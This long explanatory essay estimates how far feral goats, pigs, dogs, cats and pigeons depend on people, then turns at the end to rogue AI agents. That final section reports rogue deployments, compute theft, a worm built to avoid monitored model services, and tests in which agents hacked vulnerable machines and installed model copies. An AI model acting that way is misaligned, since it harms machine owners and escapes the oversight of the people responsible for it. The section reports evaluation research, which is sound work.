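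The last goats were hard to remove. Hunters visited only irregularly after 1982, and officials wrongly declared the island free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990. A better-trained team killed 65 more in 1999, eliminating the original population. The remaining goats had therefore sustained a population for 17 years without human help and despite irregular hunting.

Pinta probably could not have fed 20,000 goats for long. That is about 570 goats per square kilometre of vegetation, and they were already destroying habitat and causing erosion. Hunters intervened before a food shortage could reduce the population, so nobody knows at what size it would have settled. The dependent fraction is 0 whether the island could support 2,000 goats or 20,000, because people weren't supplying the goats with anything.

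Goats can live far from people because domestication changed their feeding so little. Herders commonly let goats browse for themselves, and a goat on an uninhabited island can go on eating leaves, shrubs and grass. It can switch plants when one runs out, whereas a dog from a refuse dump has to learn to kill prey and replace most of its diet.

Pinta is one of many islands where people have released goats. People have introduced feral goats to at least 397 islands, according to Campbell and colleagues, and released them on 13 islands in the Galápagos, according to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*. *Feral goat eradications on islands* counts at least 120 islands where people have removed them. People don't need to eradicate goats that would die out if left alone, so these campaigns are good evidence that many island populations were self-sustaining. However, a list of eradications leaves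 out the islands where goats disappeared on their own.

### How often releases failed

The Auckland Islands, about 465 km south of New Zealand, have a record of failures as well as successes. Russell and Horn (2020), in *Introduced land mammals and their impacts on the birds*, compiled the introductions there since Europeans found the islands in 1806. Counting the entries in their list by species gives this result:

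| Animal | Introductions | Still present, or lasted until eradicated | Died out | Killed for food, removed or dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goats | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Pigs | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sheep | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Cattle | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dogs | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The categories are imprecise, because one entry may cover several landings and visitors probably ate some of the animals in groups listed as having died out. Even so, 10 of the 12 goat introductions failed, in sharp contrast to Pinta.

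Many of these releases involved only two or three animals, so a single accident could wipe out the group. Russell and Horn note that several species needed more than one introduction before becoming established. On the main island, goats died out twice, in the 1840s and 1860s, before a third group, landed in the late 1880s, lasted about a century. Island size doesn't explain which groups lasted. Goats survived for 79 years on Ocean Island, which covers only 12 hectares, but died out within a year on Adams Island, which is about 800 times larger.

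Where goats did survive, they were sparse. By the 1970s, about 100 lived on some 40 km² at the northern end of the main island. That is 2.5 per square kilometre, less than a two-hundredth of the density on Pinta's vegetated land in 1971. The climate is one likely reason. Rain falls on more than 300 days a year, and the average maximum in the warmest month is only about 10.5°C, according to *Analysis of spatiotemporal patterns of home range use and habitat selection* (Anderson, Latham and colleagues, 2022).

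The goats nevertheless lived entirely on wild food. *Diet of feral goats and feral pigs on Auckland Island, New Zealand* (Chimera, Coleman and Parkes, 1995) reports the stomach contents of goats that hunters shot in 1989. The goats had eaten at least 50 plant species, but a tree (southern rātā), a tussock grass and a seaweed made up more than half of the food by dry weight. Hunters killed the last goats on the island in 1991. A few years earlier, people had moved 67 goats to farms on New Zealand's South Island, where the captive line died out by the end of the 1990s.

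These small populations were as independent as Pinta's huge one, because the dependent fraction doesn't measure population size or a new population's chance of surviving its first years.

### The pigs of Auckland Island

Pigs have lived on Auckland Island, the largest of the Auckland Islands at 459 km², since a ship's captain landed some there in 1807. People released more nearby in 1840, and founded and abandoned small settlements between 1842 and 1856. A few farms followed, and the last closed around 1910. Coastwatchers lived on the island during the Second World War, but since then the pigs have had no residents to live off. They still occupy the whole island apart from its steepest cliffs.

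The pigs eat food from the island and the sea, none of which depends on people. Chimera and colleagues examined the stomachs of pigs shot in 1989 and found that plants made up 61% of the contents by dry weight. A single species of megaherb, a group of large-leaved plants typical of islands in this region, made up 38%. Earthworms and related worms made up another 26%. These proportions could differ at other times of year. Other studies found that the pigs also eat insects, shellfish, seaweed, stranded fish and seals, and seabirds.

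There is less agreement on how many pigs there are:

- A 1991 estimate put the number at 760 to 1,140, according to Cox, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *A local eradication pilot study of methods for feral pig eradication*.
- The Department of Conservation's *Auckland Island Pig Eradication* (2017), a reply to a member of the public, gives a range of 860 to 2,000 and describes a minister's figure of 5,000 as a slip of the tongue.
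- Cox and colleagues arrived at about 723 in 2019, by clearing one peninsula of pigs and scaling up.

The last estimate is based on only 15 pigs. The researchers divided that number by the peninsula's 951 hectares and multiplied by the area of the whole island. With so few animals, even if pigs were equally common everywhere, which they are not, chance alone could produce island totals from about 400 to 1,200. The three estimates therefore don't show that numbers are falling. The department also reports large swings in numbers between years, which Cox and colleagues link to changes in habitat and food.

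The pig population has crashed at least once, after reaching large numbers in the north during the nineteenth century. Anderson and colleagues think the pigs had outgrown their food supply. Megaherbs now grow mainly where pigs can't reach them, and pigs have destroyed most of the seabird colonies they can get to. Tracked pigs had home ranges averaging 14 km² in 2007–08, and one pig's range covered 36 km², which is consistent with sparse food.

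Similar shortages may have wiped out the pigs on smaller islands. Visitors to Enderby Island, which covers about 7 km², saw more than 100 pigs at one time around 1850, but there were none by 1856. Settlers may have eaten the last of them. People released more pigs in 1867, and a visitor reported in 1886 that the animals were in poor condition. They were gone by about 1887, when the settlers had been away for 30 years, so hunger is a more likely cause than hunting. Auckland Island is about 66 times larger, so pigs there have more places to look when food runs short in one area.

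The main island's pigs still like farm food. In *Survey of introduced mammals and invertebrates on Auckland Island, March–April 2015*, Russell, Horn and colleagues (2018) put out eight kinds of bait, including dried maize, fish and commercial pig feed. The one boar that found them ate about 10 litres of maize in a little over two days, before finishing any of the others. This is only one boar, but it shows why a taste for crops is poor evidence of dependence on them. Its population had lived without crops for generations, yet anyone who saw only what it ate that week would have thought it depended on them.

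### Dingoes and the wild dogs of New Guinea

Goats and pigs kept their ability to live off the land, but dogs that can do so are rare. In *Genetic inference of the mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs*, Natoli, Bonanni and colleagues (2021) name three populations that did not rely on people for food or new dogs over the long term: Australia's dingoes, the highland wild dogs of New Guinea, and dogs that once lived on Isabela Island in the Galápagos.

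Dogs that behave like wild animals may still live on food from people, as Natoli and colleagues found on the edge of Rome. Almost all of the 97 dogs they studied persistently avoided people, and those that had not been neutered chose their own mates and raised pups in dens in a nature reserve. But every morning volunteers brought them more slaughterhouse meat than they could eat. There were about 30 dogs per square kilometre.

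The dingo is the clearest case of independence. *Narrow genetic basis for the Australian dingo* used Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, to trace dingoes' origins. It found few male lineages, and earlier work had found few female ones. A small number of dogs probably arrived from New Guinea on one or a few occasions, and the population then stayed isolated. A steady supply of new dogs should have left many more lineages in dingo DNA. If the population lasted thousands of years without newcomers, its births must have made up for its deaths on average.

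*Elucidating biogeographical patterns in Australian native canids using genome wide SNPs* (Cairns, Shannon and colleagues, 2018) describes dingoes as Australia's apex predator, meaning that no other animal regularly preys on them. They are now under threat from farmers and governments, who kill them to protect livestock, and from interbreeding with domestic dogs. Domestic dogs therefore add animals and genes to the population, but dingoes sustained themselves long before that began.

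The Y-chromosome study found that dingoes and New Guinea dogs share much of their ancestry, so they are not fully separate examples. Both may have inherited the same ability to live wild. Their ancestors also left the main dog population long before people created most modern breeds, so they provide little evidence about whether the descendants of European pets or farm dogs could manage by themselves. The dogs on Isabela are the only accepted example of such descendants doing so.

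### The dogs of Isabela

*Eradication and control of feral and free-ranging dogs in the Galapagos Islands* (Barnett, 1986) reports that a hunting party apparently abandoned several dogs on Isabela in 1835. A British visitor reported wild dogs there in 1868, and the island's two villages were founded in 1897 and 1903. Dogs had therefore lived on Isabela for decades before it had a village they could stray from, although passing ships could have left a few more.

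Once there were villages, strays could have kept the wild population going. Reponen, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic and morphometric evidence on a Galápagos Island exposes founder effects*, tested this with DNA and body measurements from 92 of the feral dogs. The dogs should have had varied ancestry if strays had kept joining, but should have been closely related, even in different parts of the island, if they all descended from a few founders.

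The results suggested that the dogs descended from a few founders. One maternal and one paternal lineage predominated in all three of the island's dog populations, and genetic diversity was low. The pattern of diversity also suggested that the dogs had spread in steps, with a few animals from one area founding the population in the next. Some strays may have joined them, since the dominant lineages were not necessarily the only ones. Barnett, one of the researchers on the later genetic study, had earlier drawn a likely family tree that included German shepherds, Great Danes and other breeds introduced up to 1930. But the DNA makes it unlikely that the population needed regular newcomers.

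The dogs on the coast lived by hunting and scavenging native animals. Barnett reports that marine iguanas were the only or main item in 35% to 88% of their droppings, depending on the place. About a third of the droppings contained penguin. The dogs also ate other seabirds and young sea lions and fur seals.

The dogs may have been eating their prey faster than it could breed. An earlier study estimated that dogs killed about 27% of the area's marine iguanas in one year, more than Barnett thought the iguanas could sustain. Barnett also estimated that dogs killed over 200 penguins a year in an area that held 500 to 900, or about 22% to 40% of them. Dogs had hunted iguanas on part of this coast since at least 1934 and had not exhausted their prey by the eradication campaign in the 1980s. It is unknown whether they would have done so later.

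In the highlands, the dogs probably depended more on cattle that had also gone wild. A visitor in 1913 called the dogs a "terrible plague" on the cattle. The dogs did not need people to feed them, but they may have needed these cattle, which people had introduced.

The island never had very many dogs, despite one claim of 5,000. Later estimates put the number in the south of the island at 200 to 500. The number poisoned fits that range. Barnett estimated that the campaign killed about 200 dogs on the coast in its first three months and another 80 on the Cerro Azul volcano. Even 500 dogs spread over the whole island, which Barnett gives as 2,400 km², would be only about 0.2 per square kilometre, less than a hundredth of the density of the dogs fed outside Rome.

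### What Isabela offered that Abruzzo did not

The feral dogs of Abruzzo, in the Italian mountains, fed at dumps and raised too few pups to replace the adults they lost. The dogs on Isabela had three obvious advantages over them.

Their prey was easy to catch. Animals on islands without native predators often have little fear, and Barnett cites Charles Darwin's warning about the havoc a new predator could cause there. Large male iguanas let dogs come close before fleeing, and many sat far from any refuge while defending a territory. A dog with little hunting skill could probably kill one, whereas an Italian deer or boar is a much harder target.

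People also left most of Isabela's remote dogs alone until 1981, and those dogs had no village dumps to feed from. In Abruzzo, by contrast, people caused most of the losses of adult dogs. The dogs there fed at village dumps, but living near villages also exposed them to poison and guns.

Finally, the island had no native land predators to compete with the dogs or kill their pups. The dogs kept feral cats out of the areas where they were active, and cats moved in after the poisoning. In Abruzzo, a fox killed some of the pups, and wolves lived in the same region.

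Isabela had all three of these, so we can't tell which mattered most. Still, fresh water was so scarce along the north coast that the dogs there could not go far inland.

Events after the eradication suggest that such conditions are rare. Dogs still roam around the Galápagos settlements, but Reponen and colleagues report that no feral population has re-established itself in the remote areas since the 1980s. This is further evidence that strays had not sustained the earlier feral dogs, because strays remained and did not replace them. But people also tried to prevent a return. Barnett recommended repeated poisoning where dogs remained and tested sterilising village males by injection, so some potential founders may have died or failed to breed.

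Dogs on the Auckland Islands may be a counterexample to Isabela. Russell and Horn list dogs on the main island from 1842 until they died out in 1887, more than 30 years after the settlers had left. However, Russell and colleagues' 2018 survey lists the dogs as removed in 1856. If 1887 is right, the dogs lasted a generation without residents, then died out despite plenty of seabirds and no native land predators.

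### Past help and continuing help

People introduced all of these animals, and some also benefited from other changes people had made. On Pinta, whalers and other sailors had killed most of the giant tortoises, once the island's largest plant-eaters, long before the goats arrived. Campbell and colleagues think the tortoises probably had little effect on the vegetation by around 1900, so the goats may have found more to eat than they would have in 1800. On Isabela, the highland dogs could hunt cattle that people had introduced.

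None of this makes the animals dependent in the sense of the removal test. The tortoises stayed scarce without sailors returning each year to kill more, and the cattle bred without help. In 1970, people were mostly a danger to the goats, pigs and dogs. If everyone had vanished that year, the animals would still have had what they were living on.

Goats may need people to start a population on an island, but not to sustain it. In October 2003, a search team on Pinta found a single male whose colouring did not match the original herd. Campbell and colleagues concluded that fishermen had almost certainly brought it, as they had brought goats to nearby Marchena, which had been free of them for more than 30 years. The male did not need people to feed it, but without a mate it could not have founded a population.

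People can also keep helping animals they don't feed, by removing their predators. On Isabela, about 1,800 cattle lived on the southwestern slope of Cerro Azul when dogs were active there. After people poisoned the dogs, the number rose to more than 3,000. If the poisoning caused the entire increase, the cattle's dependent fraction for dog control was 1 − 1,800/3,000, or 0.4. Attributing the entire increase to the poisoning is probably too confident, because there was no comparison area and the unusually heavy rains of 1982–83 may have produced more grass. Still, the case shows how a herd that eats only wild plants could owe much of its size to people. Kauai's chickens may benefit similarly from the absence of mongooses, although people never established mongooses there in the first place.

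### Pigs in North America

Unlike the pigs on Auckland Island, feral pigs on the North American mainland have crops to eat and hunters who have moved them to new places.

Pigs can live in North America without crops. On Santa Cruz Island, a nature reserve off California, an eradication team killed 5,036 of them in 14 months. That is about 20 per square kilometre, compared with fewer than 2 on Auckland Island in 2019. A mild climate can evidently support far more pigs than a cold one.

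Crops could still raise the pigs' numbers well above what wild land would support. As with the invented pigs that lived on refuse, this depends on how much wild food the pigs can find when the fields are bare, and researchers can't learn that from maize in a pig's stomach at harvest. They would need to compare survival and litter sizes in farmed and unfarmed areas over several years, including years when acorns were scarce, and allow for farmers shooting more pigs near crops.

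Transport by hunters affects where pigs live more than whether they can persist. Genetic studies can detect this transport because pigs that walk into an area should resemble their neighbours, while pigs that arrive by truck may be most closely related to a distant population. But DNA evidence that people moved some pigs doesn't show that people must keep bringing more for the new population to survive. At Fukushima, escaped farm pigs left their DNA in the local wild boar, which already lived there.

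On the main island of the Auckland Islands, two introductions of goats failed before a third succeeded, which suggests that repeated attempts matter most when a population is starting. Hunters who keep releasing pigs may therefore establish them where a single release would have failed. The pigs can spread by themselves once births exceed deaths, but until then the releases only maintain a sink population.

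### Two readings of Australia's rangeland goats

Feral goats in Australia's dry rangelands are less independent of people than those on Pinta. They breed without help and browse on wild plants, but they drink from tanks, bores and dams that people built for sheep and cattle, and they do better where people suppress dingoes.

Water can limit how much pasture goats use. In dry weather they have to return to drink, so they can graze only within a certain distance of a water point. If they feed up to 4 km from water, one water point gives them access to about 50 km² (π × 4²). A hypothetical district with one natural spring and nine widely spaced tanks, each supporting 200 goats, would have 2,000 goats. If the tanks closed and the spring could still support only 200, the dependent fraction for artificial water would be 0.9.

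The fraction could be close to 0 in hills with many natural waterholes, where closing the tanks might only make the goats walk elsewhere to drink. The dry season or a drought is the better time to test how much goats depend on the tanks. After a wet season, they can drink from temporary pools and get more moisture from green plants, so a survey then could find them far from any tank.

Dingoes make the total effect of people on goat numbers harder to predict. People who leave a sheep station stop maintaining its pumps and stop shooting and poisoning dingoes. Goats that crowded around the last few waterholes would be easier for returning dingoes to find. But landholders also round up and sell goats, so removing people would end a major cause of loss. Isabela's cattle increased after the dogs were removed, which suggests that predators can greatly affect herd size, but goats may be easier or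 harder to kill than cattle, and dingoes differ from Isabela's dogs.

Rangeland goats can be considered independent because they live on wild food, and some would probably survive around natural water if every farm closed. They can also be considered commensals that depend on the pastoral industry for water and protection instead of refuse. The first view is better for predicting whether Australia would still have feral goats without people, but the second may be better for predicting how many it would have, particularly in flat country where nearly all the permanent water is artificial.

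After pastoralists left, a bore that needs a pump could soon stop supplying water, but an earth dam they had built might go on catching rain for years. Goats using the dam would not need anyone to maintain it until it silted up or burst, so a count taken soon after the farms closed could make them look more independent of people than they were.

Researchers could test the second reading directly by closing water points over a large enough area. If they fenced off a single tank, the goats could move to the next one, just as Singapore's pigeons could leave an empty food centre. A fair trial would close every artificial water source across a wide district, leave another district unchanged, and follow collared goats in both through at least one long dry period. Keeping dingo control the same in both districts would isolate the effect of water. Ending it in part of each would show how much the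 goats depend on protection from dingoes.

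## How large a share of free-living domestic animals depends on people

Dogs and pigeons probably make up most of the world's free-roaming domestic animals, and most of them probably rely on people. A rough calculation suggests people sustain 56% to 87% of all free-roaming domestic animals. But nobody has measured this share, and several of the population figures behind the estimate are guesses. The share would also be much lower if it were based on the number of populations or the land area they occupy instead of the number of animals.

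### How many dogs there are, and how many roam

Writers usually say that the world has 700 to 900 million dogs and that about 75% of them roam freely. Hughes and Macdonald (2013) reached the figure of 700 million in *A review of the interactions between free-roaming domestic dogs and wildlife* by combining estimates for countries and continents. Writers also cite older totals of 400 and 500 million, but Gompper (2014) points out in *Free-Ranging Dogs and Wildlife Conservation* that neither source gives its calculation.

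Gompper's own total is 987 million. He estimated the number for each country as follows:

dogs = people ÷ people per dog

Gompper did this separately for towns and countryside where possible, using local surveys. For countries without a survey, he used the regional average. The world total is sensitive to these borrowed ratios. Rural China accounts for 245 million dogs, a quarter of the total, because Gompper applied the ratio found in rural Mongolia, one dog for every 2.9 people, to its 711 million people. Yet his compilation includes a survey of rural China that found 0.54 dogs per household. With four people per household, that would mean about 96 million dogs, and the world total would fall to about 840 million.

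Even pet dogs in rich countries are hard to count. Gompper's table lists 9.5 million dogs in the United Kingdom, but The Independent reported that a 2025 study by McMillan and colleagues found more than 13 million. Growth in dog ownership may explain part of the difference.

The 75% figure is harder to trace. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* (Smith, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) took both it and the total of 700 million from an earlier publication. Live Science's *Don't Just Blame Cats* attributes it to Hughes and Macdonald, but says only that free-roaming dogs "are thought to account for" that share. Natoli and colleagues credit Gompper, whose world table does not separate roaming dogs from confined ones. Humane World for Animals' *Free-roaming dog population surveys* (2025) applies a share of 70–75% to a total of 1 billion. None of these sources describes a count that produced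 the percentage, so it is best treated as a repeated guess.

Figures also change meaning as authors repeat them. Gompper estimated that India has 58.6 million dogs of all kinds, but Bhalla and colleagues cite him as estimating 59 million free-ranging dogs. *Evaluation of Dynamics, Demography and Estimation of Free-Roaming Dog Population*, a study from Herat, Afghanistan, describes the 75% as "stray", although the figure includes dogs with owners.

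*Global Dog Populations*, a 2020 letter from the animal welfare organisation WellBeing International, gives a much lower estimate. It puts the total at about 800 million dogs, of which about 300 million are "street dogs", whose movements nobody controls. The organisation used surveys from different regions and found that a country's income and the rural share of its population give a reasonable picture of how its dogs live. It counts pets that roam for part of the day as private dogs, which may explain some of the gap. Published estimates of free-roaming dogs range from 300 million to 750 million.

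### Pigeons, cats, pigs and goats

Farfán Aguilar and colleagues put the world population of feral pigeons at 165 to 330 million, citing an earlier work, but do not say how the range was calculated. The upper figure is exactly twice the lower one, which suggests a rule of thumb, such as a number of pigeons per city resident, more than a count.

For feral cats there are national estimates but no well-supported world total. Legge, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Enumerating a continental-scale threat*, review several of them and add their own for Australia:

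| Country | Feral cats | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2.1–6.3 million | 2016 | Density estimates from 91 natural sites, plus a separate estimate for towns, farms and dumps |
| Great Britain | 813,000 | 1995 | Questionnaires to farmers, and field surveys in four urban areas |
| United States | 30 million | 2013 | Statistical model using data from five studies |
| United States | 60–100 million | 2004 | Less well supported than the 2013 figure |
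| Southern Canada | 1.4–4.2 million | 2013 | Numbers from media reports, modelled against human population density |

The Canadian method assumes that cat numbers follow human numbers, so it can't show whether they do. Australia's earlier figures of 15 to 20 million cats were also untested guesses, though officials and campaigners used them widely.

Large feral animals such as pigs and goats should be easier to count in open country. Legge and colleagues note that aerial surveys give reasonably precise numbers for some large animals in Australia, mainly those that people sell or that damage farms. But these surveys do not give a world total, and counts from single islands are not a reliable basis for estimating the number on a continent.

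### Counting Australia's cats in two kinds of place

The Australian study is a good model for measuring dependence because it estimated the number of cats in natural surroundings separately from the number in places that people have heavily modified. The second group were ownerless cats in towns, on intensive farms and at rubbish dumps, and the researchers defined these cats as relying largely on food from human activity.

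Legge and colleagues collected density estimates for the natural areas from 78 sites on the mainland and Tasmania and 13 on smaller islands. They modelled how density varied with rainfall, temperature, tree cover, rugged terrain, land use and the presence of foxes, then predicted the number of cats in each square kilometre. The predictions add up to an average of 2.07 million cats, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.40 to 3.45 million. The total falls to 1.39 million after widespread drought and rises to 5.56 million after long wet periods, when rabbits and rodents multiply.

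For the modified areas, they added solitary cats to cats living in colonies around rich sources of food:

- 53,768 km² × 8.2 cats per km² ≈ 441,000 solitary cats
- 10,370 feeding sites × 26 cats per colony ≈ 270,000 colony cats

In an average year, modified places hold about 0.71 million of Australia's 2.78 million feral cats, or about 26%, on 0.7% of the land. The share is 34% after drought and 11% after wet periods because the model varies the bush population with rainfall but keeps the population in modified places fixed.

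The estimate for modified places is much weaker than the other one. Its densities and colony sizes come partly from Europe, North America and South Africa, and it assumes that each of the 10,370 sites has a colony, although the researchers only identified them as places that could feed one. With the lowest and highest figures in the literature, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 2.56 million cats, or 3% to 55% of the total in an average year. Legge and colleagues note that animal shelters take in 65,000 cats a year, about 9% of their central estimate, a share they find plausible. This is a weak check because nobody knows what percentage of ownerless cats reaches a shelter.

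The 26% would equal the dependent fraction only if every cat in the modified places died without people and the loss had no effect on cats elsewhere. The fraction would be lower if some town cats survived by moving to the bush, which they might. Genetic studies show that cats from modified places and the bush interbreed, and the fraction would be higher if the bush population needs newcomers from towns and farms to maintain its numbers. Legge and colleagues call for research on this exchange.

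### A weighted estimate

To combine several kinds of animal, we can multiply the size of each population by its dependent fraction, add up the results and divide by the total number of animals:

overall share = (N₁d₁ + N₂d₂ + …) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here N is the number of animals in a population and d is its dependent fraction for everything people supply. The table uses this formula with assumed values, as an illustration and not a measurement:

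| Animals | Number assumed | Low fraction | High fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-roaming dogs | 500 million | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Feral pigeons | 250 million | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Feral cats | 100 million | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Feral pigs and goats | 50 million | 0 | 0.30 |
| **All** | **900 million** | **0.56** | **0.87** |

With the low fractions, people sustain 350 million dogs, 125 million pigeons and 25 million cats, a total of 500 million of the 900 million animals. With the high fractions, they sustain 785 million.

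The number of dogs is close to 75% of 700 million, and the number of pigeons is the middle of the published range. The figure for cats is a guess near the top of the four countries' combined estimates, and the figure for pigs and goats is not based on a count. The calculation leaves out chickens, horses and other animals.

The dependent fractions are also judgements, but partly guided by evidence. Dogs in rural Zimbabwe got about 88% of their food from people, which lies between the two values for dogs. Campaigns against feeding pigeons roughly halved their numbers while leaving other human food in place, so 0.5 is probably too low for pigeons. The values for cats range from about the Australian share to slightly above the Tokunoshima estimate that assumes cats there could catch no more prey than they do now. Pigs and goats on remote islands need nothing from people, but some elsewhere rely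 on crops or artificial water.

The uncertainty about how many dogs roam has little effect on the overall share. That share would be 51% to 85% with 300 million dogs instead of 500 million, and 59% to 89% with 750 million. The fraction of dogs that depends on people matters more, since raising it from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 14 percentage points by itself. Better evidence of what dogs do when a dump closes would therefore improve the estimate more than another world count of dogs.

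### Leaving out dogs with owners

Many free-roaming dogs have owners, and some people would not call them free-living. How many would remain without them is unclear, because local surveys give very different results:

- In the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu, 40% of 1,125 free-roaming dogs had no known owner or household, according to *Spatial distribution and population dynamics of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs*.
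- In Madagascar, 62 of 400 dogs were strays or had unknown owners, according to *Dog ecology and rabies control including canine vaccination coverage*.
- In Zambia, 65% of dogs were owned but roamed freely, and *Rabies vaccinations at the rural–urban divide* reports no ownerless dogs at all. But this survey questioned households, which is a poor way to find dogs that belong to none.
- Great Britain has no measurable population of ownerless dogs living free, according to *A first estimate of the structure and density of the populations*.

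Ownership is not always clear either. Gompper reports that some people in rural India feed and handle particular dogs but tell surveyors they don't own them.

Gompper suggests that perhaps 10% of the world's dogs, or about 100 million, are ownerless, citing a survey of six districts in Madagascar's capital. Using that figure in the table instead of 500 million lowers the overall share to between 44% and 81%, because dogs have the highest dependent fractions and counting fewer of them gives more weight to cats, pigs and goats. The drop is moderate because ownerless dogs also need refuse and handouts.

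### Counting populations or land

Counting populations instead of individual animals can reverse the result. Suppose a region has one city with 100,000 pigeons, 80% of which depend on people, and nine islands with 100 goats each, which need nothing from people. People sustain 80,000 of the 100,900 animals, or 79%, but nine of the ten populations are independent. People have put goats on hundreds of islands, and each surviving herd would count as much as all the pigeons in a city.

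This method has a serious problem: its result depends on where we draw the boundaries between populations. An island herd is clearly one population, but India's street dogs could be counted as a single population or as one per village. Counting by village would add hundreds of thousands of dependent populations, which would outnumber the goat islands.

Independence also looks much more common when measured by land area instead of by number of cats. Feral cats live on more than 99.8% of Australia's land, but the modified places cover only 0.7% of the country. If the cats elsewhere need nothing from people, independent cats occupy over 99% of the land where feral cats live but make up about 74% of the cats.

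Dogs show an even larger contrast. Gompper considers dog populations that live without human food to be rare outside Australia, but dingoes and other wild dogs occupy almost the whole Australian mainland. If they were as sparse as the feral dogs of Isabela once were, at about 0.2 per square kilometre, there would be about 1.5 million of them, or 0.3% of 500 million free-roaming dogs.

The number of animals shows how many would be lost without people, and the area shows how much of the land could still have them.

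### Animals that nobody counts

Animals that live near people are easier to count, which probably makes the dependent share look too high. Gompper's method has this bias because it multiplies human numbers by a ratio, so it puts no dogs on uninhabited land. His figure for Australia comes from a pet industry body and does not appear to include dingoes.

Field counts can also miss animals. *Population Estimation Methods for Free-Ranging Dogs* (Belo, Werneck and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 26 studies. Eight of them simply counted dogs, and seven of those ignored differences in how easy the dogs were to see. Such a count would miss shy dogs in woodland more often than dogs lying in a market. Feral cats are also hard to find, because they are mostly nocturnal and avoid traps. Legge and colleagues found no density estimates for Australia's rainforests, wetlands, mangroves or dense heaths.

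The bias is reversed in Australia, where concern about native wildlife has led researchers to study cats in the bush far more than cats in towns.

If the count missed 100 million animals that need nothing from people, the low estimate of the share that depends on people would fall from 56% to 50% and no longer be a majority. The high estimate would fall to 50% only if the count missed 670 million such animals, which is much less likely.

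A different bias makes domestic animals look better at surviving on their own than they are, because failed feral populations usually leave no record. Most goat introductions on the Auckland Islands failed, and we know this only because visitors recorded what they released and what they later found. Without those notes, a biologist arriving in 1980 would have seen one herd thriving without people and might have concluded that goats released there generally survive.

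This doesn't affect the number of animals alive today, but it does affect the dependent fractions, which are predictions about what would happen without people. Dingoes and the dogs of Isabela are both successes, so an estimate of how many village dogs could live by hunting that is based only on them ignores the failures. The failures can also mislead, because many of them began with only two or three animals, whereas hundreds of millions of dogs would be left to try if people disappeared.

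Populations that depended on people can disappear from the record too. If a dump closed decades ago and its dogs starved, researchers surveying the area today would find neither. The dependent populations they can study are mostly those whose food has kept coming, so depending on people may look more secure than it is.

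## Rogue AI that runs on other people's machines

Like a city pigeon, a rogue AI would need things that people supply. The most basic is compute (processors and the time to run on them). AI agents have already used people's computers and websites without permission, and in tests they have copied working models onto new machines. But no population of agents in the tests and incidents described here kept itself going for long without people running it.

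### What an agent needs and where it could get it

An AI agent combines a model, which decides what to do next, with a program called a harness, which carries out those decisions by running commands or opening web pages. The agent can act only while the model is running, so it needs compute and electricity. It also needs either the model's weights, which are the stored numbers that make up the model, or access to a model that someone else hosts. It needs a network to reach other machines, and often money and accounts to pay for services.

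A capable language model usually runs on one or more GPUs, which are powerful specialised processors, while the harness can run on an ordinary office computer and send requests to a model elsewhere. An agent can therefore be active on one machine and depend on a model on another, much as the cats caught in Tokunoshima's forest got most of their food in the villages.

An agent could find all this most easily inside the company that developed it, where the processors, electricity and weights are already together. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" there, meaning copies that run without the company's permission. It suggests that models might do this because developers reward them for solving hard problems by any means available, and extra compute helps. If the company notices a rogue deployment, it can end it by stopping the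 programs, cancelling their passwords and locking away the weights.

An agent steals compute by breaking into someone else's machine, and the owner unknowingly pays for the electricity. The owner can remove the software, fix the security flaw or unplug the machine. Owners have to do this for every infected machine, because any that remain can reinfect the others.

An agent with money could rent compute from a cloud provider without breaking into anything. If a suitable GPU cost $2 an hour, the agent would have to earn $48 a day to keep running on it. The provider could close the account, a bank could freeze the payments, or the agent could run out of money. None of the agents in the cases below paid for their own compute.

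Finally, an agent could use a paid model service, which runs the model on the provider's computers and answers requests sent through an account. The agent then needs only a small machine for its harness, but it depends completely on one company, which can read its requests and close the account. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues avoided these services when they built the experimental worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, because a provider could monitor or revoke its access.

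Cutting off one source might not affect an agent that has another, just as dogs that can live on either handouts or a dump survive losing one of them. If all the copies use the same paid service, losing it would stop them all.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

Researchers were studying this possibility well before the incidents of 2026. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, an early report from the Alignment Research Center, tested language-model agents (LMAs) for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to gather resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles. It warned that further training could make existing models much more competent agents, even if that training was not aimed at replication. METR, an evaluation organisation that grew out of this work, published an analysis of rogue replication in November 2024. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute,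 later built a benchmark for the same ability. AISI thinks the consequences could range from something like a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that agents using two open-weight models, which anyone can download, started separate working copies of themselves in 50% of trials with one model and 90% with the other. This was an early sign that models could install copies of themselves. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the agents could first get into someone else's computer.

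Air, Volkov and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research added that step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave agents access to a network of computers with four kinds of security flaw. To succeed, an agent had to break into a computer, find login details, and start a working model there with a copy of its own harness and instructions.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
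|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |

Results improved quickly, from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company. Developers have since released more capable models, so 81% is unlikely to be the limit.

The test has three limits. The researchers instructed the agents to replicate, so the test measured whether they could and not whether they would try, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out. The targets were intentionally vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, another company's open-weight model, instead.

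Because of this last limit, the 81% figure is mainly evidence about hacking and installing software. An Opus agent that starts a copy of Qwen has not copied itself, and the new agent would be much less capable. The 33% figure for Qwen3.6-27B is more relevant to whether a population could last, because that model copied its own weights and is small enough to run on one GPU.

The copies could also go on to attack new targets. Whether such a chain grows depends on how many attempts each copy makes before someone removes it:

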